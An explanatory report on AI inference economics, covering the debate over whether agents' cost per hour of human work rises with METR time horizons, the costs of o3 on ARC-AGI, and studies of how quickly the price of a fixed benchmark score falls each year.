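Models with longer horizons tended to cost more per hour of human work, both at their cheapest points and near their limits. Ord called this moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially. Each agent also failed half the tasks at its horizon, so if failures cost as much as successes, a success at o3's limit would cost $700 per hour.

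The range from $0.40 to $350 compares a cheap model at its best point with an expensive model at its worst. Within a single model, the rise in cost was smaller, about 9-fold for o3 and 33-fold for Grok 4. Ord warned that METR had estimated the prices of OpenAI's models from those of the expensive o1, and that he had not plotted hourly cost against release date. The chart is much better evidence for his claim that each model's last gains were expensive than for a trend over time.

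In 2026 a critic replied with a direct calculation from METR's published runs. For each model, the critic took the successful attempts at tasks close to the model's 50% horizon and divided the cost of computation by the cost of human labour. This cost ratio was typically about 3% and showed no upward trend as horizons grew from minutes to hours.

The critic mainly objects that Ord's method treats the maximum budget for any task as the cost of a typical one. Suppose a model solves most one-hour tasks for $1 each but needs $10 for a few four-hour tasks, and those successes raise its overall horizon to 1.6 hours. Dividing $10 by 1.6 gives $6.25 an hour, although the model spends far less on a typical task of that length. In METR's data, GPT-5's successes on tasks of one to two hours had a median cost of $1.29, but under Ord's method it needed a budget above $10 to reach a horizon in that range.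 The critic calculated that the method overstates the median hourly cost by 9 to 64 times, depending on the model. Even uncorrected, the hourly cost in the newer data was $5 to $59, well below the human rate.

This objection is sound, but a company also pays for failures. If a successful run costs $a$, a failed run costs $f$ and the success rate is $p$, the computation for each success costs

$$a+\frac{1-p}{p}f$$

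At a 50% success rate, that is $a+f$. If failures cost as much as successes, the true cost ratio is 6% instead of 3%. If an agent spends ten times as much on a failure as on a success, the ratio is 33%. When the critic included failures, the typical cost rose for o1-preview, o1 and o3 but barely changed for most other models. Medians also barely reflect a few very expensive runs, which a company would have to pay for.

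The critic's strongest evidence largely avoids this problem. Another test counted a success only if it cost less than a set fraction of the wages a human would earn for the same task. Even with the limit set at 1/32 of those wages, the horizon doubled about every three months, almost as fast as with no limit. A company that stopped every run at that limit would lose at most 3.1% of the human wages on a failed attempt. If half of attempts succeeded and each was independent, computation would cost at most 6.25% of the human wages per success, on average.

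The evidence therefore favours the critic on both the level and the trend of costs. The calculation covers more and newer models and uses the actual spending on each task. It still relies on estimated prices and on tasks that software can mark, and models may succeed mainly on the cheaper tasks of a given length. MirrorCode provides a rough check using much longer tasks. An engineer would need 2 to 17 weeks to rebuild gotree, which would cost between $9,600 and $81,600 at $120 an hour and 40 hours a week. Claude Opus 4.7's run cost $251, or between 0.3% and 2.6% as much, though its copy narrowly failed.

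Even when computation is cheap, checking the AI's work can add much more to the cost of a task. Suppose a one-hour task costs $120 by hand and $3.60 per attempt by AI, with a 50% success rate. If an engineer needs 15 minutes to check each attempt, each success costs an average of $67.20, of which $7.20 is computation. At ten times the computing cost, the total would be $132, and it would be cheaper to use a person. The dispute over Ord's figures matters most when computing costs are in that higher range.

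### Bigger tasks and lavish spending

In its reply to Ord, Epoch AI credits AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt with the point that even high initial costs should be compared with what a person would charge. Greenblatt wants to reserve the term "inference scaling" for gains that come from spending more relative to the cost of a human.

Suppose a model completes one-hour tasks for $3.60 and its successor completes four-hour tasks for $14.40. The cost per task has quadrupled, but it is still 3% of an engineer's wages for the same work, so this kind of progress could continue without making AI less competitive. Now suppose the old model could complete four-hour tasks only by using eight times the computation for each doubling in task length, a rate Greenblatt gives as an example for work that is easy to check. Its cost per task would rise 64-fold to $230, or 48% of the engineer's wages. After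 one more doubling at that rate, the model would cost more than the engineer.

Greenblatt suspected that progress in 2025 had mostly come from models doing larger tasks at a similar share of human cost. He made an exception for results such as the gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which probably required unusually high spending relative to human cost. He illustrated the distinction with curves based on invented data, so they are not evidence for his view of 2025.

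Ord agreed that some rising costs seemed harmless and others troubling, but doubted that Greenblatt had drawn the line between them in the right place. Greenblatt assumed that cost and task length first rise in proportion. On METR's chart, some models initially did much better than that, with their horizons growing as about the fifth power of cost. Newer models also weren't always more efficient. Ord observed that o1 did better than o3 or GPT-5 with few tokens. And even when a new model is better at every budget, it can still cost more per hour than an older one, both at its most economical point and where it levels off.

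Greenblatt answered that METR's curves don't show the best a model can do for a given price. METR ran each agent with a large budget and then worked out what it would have scored if stopped earlier. An agent that leaves an essential step until late gets no credit at lower budgets, even if it could have finished sooner if told the limit. Ord accepted this objection, which weakens his point about the fifth power, since a model that starts slowly will appear to improve very steeply once it begins to finish tasks. METR likewise recommends telling both people and agents their budgets in advance.

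The critic's flat cost ratios fit Greenblatt's account of progress up to early 2026, but companies could still spend more. Ord said in the discussion thread with Tremlett that he wouldn't be surprised if horizons kept rising partly through higher inference spending. If computation costs only a few percent of wages, companies could increase that spending before people became cheaper.

### How far past its horizon is a model worth using?

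Stakenborg (2026) argues in *Agent Economics* that even when failed attempts are cheap, retrying soon stops being economical as tasks extend past a model's 50% horizon. In her model, the agent's cost per success grows exponentially with task length, while the human cost grows only in proportion to it.

In the simplest version, the success rate halves each time the task gets longer by one horizon $H$. If computation and checking together cost a fraction $g$ of human wages per attempt, the agent is cheaper only on tasks shorter than

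$$t=H\log_2\frac{1}{g}$$

| Checking, as a share of human cost | Limit if computation costs 3% | Limit if computation costs 0.3% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.1 horizons | 8.4 horizons |
| 10% | 2.9 horizons | 3.3 horizons |

When checking costs 10% of the human price, making computation ten times cheaper extends the useful range of task lengths by only about an eighth, while doubling the model's horizon doubles that range. Extra computation per attempt is therefore worth its cost on long tasks if it lengthens the horizon, but lower prices alone soon stop helping.

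The real cost of running an agent varies widely. *On economics of A(S)I agents*, an updated version of the analysis, puts one agent step at about $0.02 to $0.55 and an hour of human work at 50 to 120 steps. Multiplying the two low figures together, and then the two high ones, gives a range of $1 to $66 per hour of human work, or about 1% to 55% of a $120 hourly wage. At the top of that range, an agent is not worth using for tasks longer than 0.9 horizons, even if checking its work costs nothing.

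Success rates may also fall more slowly on long tasks than this model assumes. A recent reanalysis of METR's data suggests replacing $t/H$ with $(t/H)^{0.6}$. At a 3% cost, this would raise the limit from 5.1 to about 15 horizons without checking, and from 2.9 to about 6 with checking. Long tasks would then be more affordable, but someone would have to check many failures to find each success.

### What o3's puzzle scores cost

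OpenAI's o3 shows that a benchmark result can take far more computation than a customer would pay for. Ord (2025) noted that his ten-year-old child could solve an ARC-AGI puzzle in about four minutes. At its high setting, o3 made 1,024 attempts at each puzzle and wrote about 137 pages per attempt, for a total of some 43 million words per puzzle, about the length of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*.

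The benchmark's organisers first estimated that the low setting cost $20 per puzzle. In early 2025 they noticed that this assumed a price only a tenth of what OpenAI charged for o1-pro, an older and weaker model. They decided to use o1-pro's price until OpenAI announced one for o3, and this change raised the estimate to $200. Ord inferred that the estimate for the high setting had risen from $3,000 to $30,000, because it disappeared from a chart limited to results below $10,000. A person costs $3 per puzzle, so by these estimates the low setting cost about 67 times as much as human labour and the high setting 10,000 times as much.

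The revision changed o3's apparent progress as well as its price. On the original chart, o3 seemed to have broken away from the trend of the o1 models. On the revised chart, it was barely above that trend, and Ord thought its training on ARC-AGI's public puzzles could explain the remaining difference. The number of tokens o3 used had not changed, only the assumed price, and the new figure used o1-pro's price as a stand-in for o3's. Charts that use dollars can therefore shift when a company changes its prices. Using tokens avoids this problem but hides large differences in price per token between models.

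Ord was more impressed by the smaller o3-mini, which used about a thousandth of the compute and did clearly beat the earlier trend. That advance was more useful to customers. The high setting of o3 showed that a language model could solve the puzzles at some price, which matters to forecasters but wouldn't justify paying $30,000 for a $3 job.

### Matching effort to the task

Many models offer several levels of reasoning effort, and a user or a program can choose between them for each task. METR notes that giving every task the same budget produces a different cost curve from setting an average budget and dividing it among tasks according to their difficulty or the model's confidence.

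Suppose that out of 100 faults, the $1 setting always repairs 40, the $10 setting repairs those and 30 more, and neither can repair the rest. The table shows three ways to get the same 70 repairs.

| Method | Total with free checks | Total with $10 checks |
|---|---|---|
| Costly setting for everything | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| Cheap setting first, then costly for failures | $700 | $2,300 |
| Right setting known in advance | $340 | $1,040 |

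Starting with the cheap setting saves 30% when checks are free, but it loses money when each check costs more than $5, because 60 of the faults need checking twice. Predicting difficulty saves much more. About half of that saving comes from not using the costly setting on impossible tasks, which requires a model or user that can recognise when more effort won't help. Models with large calibration errors, like those Zhai and colleagues found on Humanity's Last Exam, would often misjudge this.

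The same gain in log-odds raises a 50% chance of success far more than one near 0% or 100%, so the hardest tasks aren't always the best place to use extra computation. Which tasks fall in the middle depends on the model. MIRI compared OpenAI's open models gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b at low and high effort. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as much as the smaller one from the same proportional increase in tokens. On tau2-bench, which tests agents in conversations with customers, the smaller model gained more. The ratios are rough because each comparison uses only two effort settings per model, but a rule for choosing effort that works well for one model could waste money on another.

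## How fast does a given level of performance get cheaper?

A job that is too expensive to give to a model this year may be worth giving to one next year, because the price of the same result keeps falling. Denain made this argument in a piece published by Epoch AI, responding to Ord's worry about the running cost of long answers. Ord had charted only models that were among the best available when they came out, so his chart can't show how cheaply a later model does the same work. Denain imagines an AI that can rebuild the web interface of a complex economic model, but at first only for $50,000. If prices fall tenfold a year, the same job would cost $5,000 after one year and $500 after two.

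### Three prices that can move in different directions

People often confuse the price of a token, the price of reaching a fixed score and the price of the best available score. The table shows all three over a year on a hypothetical benchmark.

| Price | This year | Next year |
|---|---|---|
| A million tokens | $10 | $5 |
| A 60% score, per task | $1.00 (100,000 tokens) | $0.10 (20,000 tokens) |
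| The best available score, per task | $1.00 (for 60%) | $5.00 (for 80%, with 1 million tokens) |

The price per token halves, and the newer model needs only a fifth as many tokens to score 60%, so reaching that score costs a tenth as much. But a customer who always buys the best available score pays five times as much as before.

Token prices are a poor guide to what a task costs. *The Price Reversal Phenomenon* (Zou, 2026) compares eight reasoning models on 12 kinds of task. In 32% of the pairings, the model with the lower listed price cost more in total, by a factor of up to 28. Gemini 3 Flash's listed price was 80% below GPT-5.4's, yet it cost 38% more to run, which implies that it used roughly seven times as many tokens.

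In Denain's main example, the price per token rose while the cost of reaching a given score fell. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini at high effort used about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath. In December, GPT-5.2 at low effort used about 5 million for the same score. Token use fell almost ninefold, but each token cost nearly three times as much, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months. That is about fivefold a year, at the low end of the 5- to 10-fold annual decline that Denain gives as a very rough trend.

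### How researchers measure the decline

The most detailed estimate comes from *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), a study for Epoch AI that covers five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess. For each date since 2023, Roodman looked for the cheapest way to reach a given score, across models, effort settings and token budgets. The cost fell by an average of 47% a quarter, which compounds to about a 13-fold fall each year.

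*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports that the cost of matching a given score falls 16- to 19-fold a year for mathematics and 7- to 10-fold a year for games. The rate depends even more on how long ago a model first reached that score. The cost falls at a rate of 75-fold a year just after the score is first reached, but at only 4.7-fold a year two years later.

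Their most striking example comes from the steep early part of this curve. In January 2025, a model in OpenAI's o3 series could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question. The cost fell 725-fold, or more than 80-fold a year, which is far from typical.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, which first appeared in November 2025, used a regression. They took Epoch AI's records of how many tokens each model used on a benchmark and multiplied them by the lowest token prices on offer at the time, which they recovered from archived web pages. Then they fitted

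$$\log P=\beta_0+\beta_1\ln\frac{s}{1-s}+\beta_2t$$

where $P$ is the cost of running the benchmark, $s$ is the score and $t$ is the date. The coefficient $\beta_2$ gives the yearly change in cost for models with the same score. In the main version they kept only "best-value" models, meaning those that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost. They also ran it on open-weight models alone, whose parameters anyone can download and run.

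| Benchmark | Yearly fall, best-value models | 90% range | Open-weight models only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 | 4.6-fold |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 | 4.7-fold |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32.2 | Too few models |

Gundlach and colleagues put the fall in the price of a given level of performance at 5- to 10-fold a year. Their result for software comes from only 13 data points, so it is compatible with no decline.

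Over the same period, April 2024 to November 2025, the cost of running the best-scoring model rose 3- to 18-fold a year. If last year's record is now 5 to 10 times cheaper to match, and this year's record costs 3 to 18 times what last year's did when it was new, then gaining the last few points multiplies the cost by 15 to 180. The estimate is rough because each benchmark had only five to seven record-setting models.

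Some of the improvement in scores came from higher spending. Among best-value models, log-odds on GPQA Diamond rose by 1.30 a year, but by only 0.68 when Gundlach and colleagues held the cost of running the benchmark fixed. A score starting at 50% would reach 79% after a year at the first rate and 66% at the second. On the mathematics and software tests, holding cost fixed made much less difference.

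People who test new models face rising evaluation costs even as a given level of performance gets cheaper. Cottier (2025), in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, estimates that thorough and timely evaluation could cost millions of dollars a year. Evaluators could save most of that money by waiting for prices to fall, but by then many people could afford to use the ability the evaluators were supposed to warn about.

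### Why the estimates differ so much

An earlier Epoch AI study, from 2025, found far faster declines. It tracked the token price of the cheapest model that could reach a given score, which fell between 9- and 900-fold a year, depending on the score. GPT-4's level of performance on MMLU cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023 and $0.18 in February 2025, a fall of about 200-fold in total, or about 17-fold a year. The price fell this much even though MMLU scores had nearly stopped rising over those two years.

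Economists who build price indexes find much slower declines. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) used weekly data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to models, and found that token prices fell by 71% a year after adjusting for capability, speed and other features. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) used a similar method on listed prices and found a fall of about 40% a year, with a 95% range of 10% to 59%.

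| Study | What it measures | Period | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Token price of the cheapest model at a fixed score | Up to early 2025 | 9- to 900-fold |
| Roodman | Cheapest way to reach a fixed score | 2023 to 2026 | 13-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Benchmark cost at a fixed score | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5- to 10-fold |
| Zhang, Zhang and Xu | Token price at fixed quality, weighted by use | February 2024 to October 2026 | 3.4-fold |
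| Zhu | Token price at fixed quality, all listings equal | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7-fold |

Gundlach and colleagues say their figure is lower than Epoch AI's earlier one because they counted the extra tokens that reasoning models generate, included far more models, and left out 2023, when prices may have been falling unusually fast. The age of the scores probably matters too. In their data, the cost of reaching the highest range of GPQA scores fell 31-fold a year, while the cost of reaching the lowest range fell only 1.7-fold, which resembles the slowdown that Roodman found. A study with many recently achieved scores will therefore show a faster average decline than one with many old scores.

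The gap between Roodman's 13-fold and Zhu's 1.7-fold is harder to explain. Zhu averages over every model on sale, while Roodman follows the cheapest one that performs well enough. But when Zhu tracked only the cheapest model above a fixed level of capability, its token price still fell by just 37% to 57% a year. Changes in the number of tokens used could explain much of the remaining gap. In Denain's example, the whole saving came from using fewer tokens, and an index of token prices would have shown an increase. Zhu could not establish a decline in the cost of a completed task, but the evidence is too limited to contradict Roodman, because the token counts came from a single date and covered only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in Epoch AI's data.

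The price indexes fell almost entirely because new models offered more for a similar price, so a customer who never switches models benefits little. Developers seldom cut the price of an existing model. Zhu found that the listed prices of models already on sale fell by only 7% a year, and in Zhang's data the prices of the most heavily used ones rose slightly. The improvement also came in bursts, and Zhu's index did not fall between January and July 2026.

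### What makes the same result cheaper

A smaller model needs less computation per token, and developers have become better at making small models capable. In distillation, they have a large model write solutions and train a small model to imitate them. Many newer models also use a "mixture of experts", in which each token passes through only some of the parameters.

Training can also shorten a model's reasoning. Denain notes that Anthropic made Claude's reasoning much less wordy between Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4. Other savings come from the software that runs the model. In speculative decoding, for example, a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them in a single pass, which takes less time than having the large model generate them one by one.

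Better chips contribute less to falling costs than one might expect. Epoch AI calculates in *chip performance per dollar* that NVIDIA's GB300 does about 37 times as much computation per dollar as the P100 did in 2016. That is an improvement of roughly 1.5-fold a year over about nine years.

Gundlach and colleagues tried to separate these causes. They assumed that competition keeps the price of open-weight models close to the cost of running them, because any company can offer the same model. The fall in open-weight prices should then reflect technology alone, and dividing it by the improvement in chips gives the contribution of better algorithms. They counted training data and distillation as part of algorithms. They attributed the faster fall in prices across all models to shrinking profit margins.

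| Source of yearly fall | GPQA Diamond | OTIS Mock AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | 3.2-fold | 3.3-fold |
| Chips | 1.4-fold | 1.4-fold |
| Competition | 1.2-fold | 2.5-fold |
| Total (product of the three) | 5.3-fold | 11.7-fold |

The figure of about threefold for algorithms is plausible but uncertain. Gundlach and colleagues assumed that chip costs fall by 30% a year, a factor of 1.43, but they cite an Epoch AI estimate that performance per dollar rises by 30%, a factor of 1.3. Using 1.3 would raise the figure for algorithms to about 3.6-fold. The figures for competition are even less certain, because the ranges for open-weight models and for all models overlap widely. Closed models might also have improved faster because their developers had better methods, which this calculation would not distinguish from competition.

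### Do benchmark prices exaggerate the fall?

A small model may match a large one's benchmark score but be worse at other tasks. Denain warns that heavily distilled models seem more brittle and do disproportionately well on benchmarks, and that there is probably a size below which no model can be a capable general agent. If so, the price of the underlying ability has fallen less than the price of a given benchmark score.

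In Zhu's results, six of the ten benchmarks that anchor the capability scale showed patterns consistent with contamination. Removing them hardly changed the ranking of the models (the correlation was 0.998), but it cut the estimated yearly fall in price from 53% to 30% under one treatment of measurement error. A price index depends on how far apart the models are as well as on their order, and contaminated tests distort the distances.

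Contamination is unlikely to explain the whole fall in cost, though. On WeirdML, which developers have had less reason to train for, the cost of matching GPT-4 still fell from about 60 cents a task to about 0.14 cents in around two years.

Part of the fall in prices may also be a subsidy, since investors cover large losses at AI companies, as one reader pointed out in a comment on Roodman and Bye's summary. But a subsidy can't account for much of a trend this steep. At 13-fold a year, prices fall about 2,200-fold in three years. If companies charged enough to cover their running costs at the start of those three years but only half of them at the end, costs would have fallen 1,100-fold, or about 10-fold a year. Even if companies ended up charging a tenth of their costs, costs would have fallen 6-fold a year. A subsidy matters more to customers who are planning ahead, because it can end.

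Another reader objected that finished work also requires retries and a person to approve the result. In the earlier example of a one-hour task, each success costs $67.20, of which only $7.20 is computation. If computation becomes 13 times cheaper, a 92% drop, the total falls by only 10%, to about $60.55. Cheaper computation helps most on tasks that software can check, and Roodman's benchmarks are drawn from such tasks.

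### Will cheap models catch up?

If each further gain takes a multiple of the compute, the developer that spends the most might eventually get little advantage from it. Gundlach, Lynch and Neil Thompson argue this in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, which MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *AI* (2026) summarises. They imagine two developers who each start by spending $1,000 on training. One raises its spending 3.6-fold every year, while the other keeps spending $1,000. Better chips and algorithms help both equally. The gap between their models' losses grows at first, then shrinks, because the richer developer is approaching the lowest achievable loss while the poorer one keeps improving without spending more.

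The scaling laws make it possible to work this out. Let $g$ be the yearly improvement from chips and algorithms, and $\gamma$ the exponent with which avoidable loss falls as compute grows. As a share of the avoidable loss at the start, the gap after $t$ years is

$$g^{-\gamma t}-(3.6g)^{-\gamma t}$$

The researchers assume that better algorithms double effective compute about every eight months and better chips double it about every two years, which together make $g$ equal to 4. The table uses the revised exponent of 0.178.

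| Year | Richer developer's spending | Gap in loss | Poorer model's avoidable loss, as a multiple of the richer's | Years until the poorer model matches the richer one's current level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3,600 | 16% | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| 3 | $47,000 | 24% | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| 6 | $2.2 million | 17% | 3.9 | 5.5 |
| 10 | $366 million | 8% | 9.8 | 9.2 |

The gap peaks after about three years and then closes, which is consistent with the argument. But the poorer developer falls further behind on the other two measures. By year 10, its model has almost ten times as much avoidable loss as the richer developer's, and it will need another nine years to reach the level the richer developer has already achieved. If mistakes on long jobs fall in proportion to avoidable loss, the richer developer's model could finish jobs nearly ten times as long.

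The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy notes three other limits of the argument. Convergence on MMLU may only reflect the test's maximum score. The argument also assumes that models learn by imitating human text, so it might not hold for models trained on synthetic data. Finally, even a small advantage can decide the outcome of a contest between opponents.

Open-weight models provide a rough test. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that the best of them were about a year behind the best closed models. According to Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, by December 2026 the lag had shrunk to about three months for the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, and was about six months for the best American one, Amazon's Ergo. In October, Epoch AI put the lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months.

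The Meek Models argument implies that with a fixed budget, the lag should grow by almost a year every year, even while the gap in loss closes, so a shorter lag does not support it. The developers of leading open-weight models have not kept their budgets fixed, and they can learn from published methods and train on the output of stronger models. Their progress therefore shows that followers can catch up quickly when they also invest, but it is little evidence of what happens to those who don't.

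Gundlach's own price data fit the argument more closely because they show what a fixed budget buys. On GPQA Diamond, the highest score below a given running cost had levelled off by late 2025, while the highest score at any cost kept rising. On the mathematics and software tests, cheaper models improved about as fast as expensive ones. As of November 2025, open-weight models offered the best value at low and mid-range prices, and closed models held most of the highest scores.

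Closed models are getting cheaper too, so the economist Alex Tabarrok thinks open-weight models threaten the leading companies less than they appear to (*The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, 2026). An open-weight model that matches last year's best closed model has to compete with what the closed model's maker now charges for that level of performance, which may be a small fraction of the original price.
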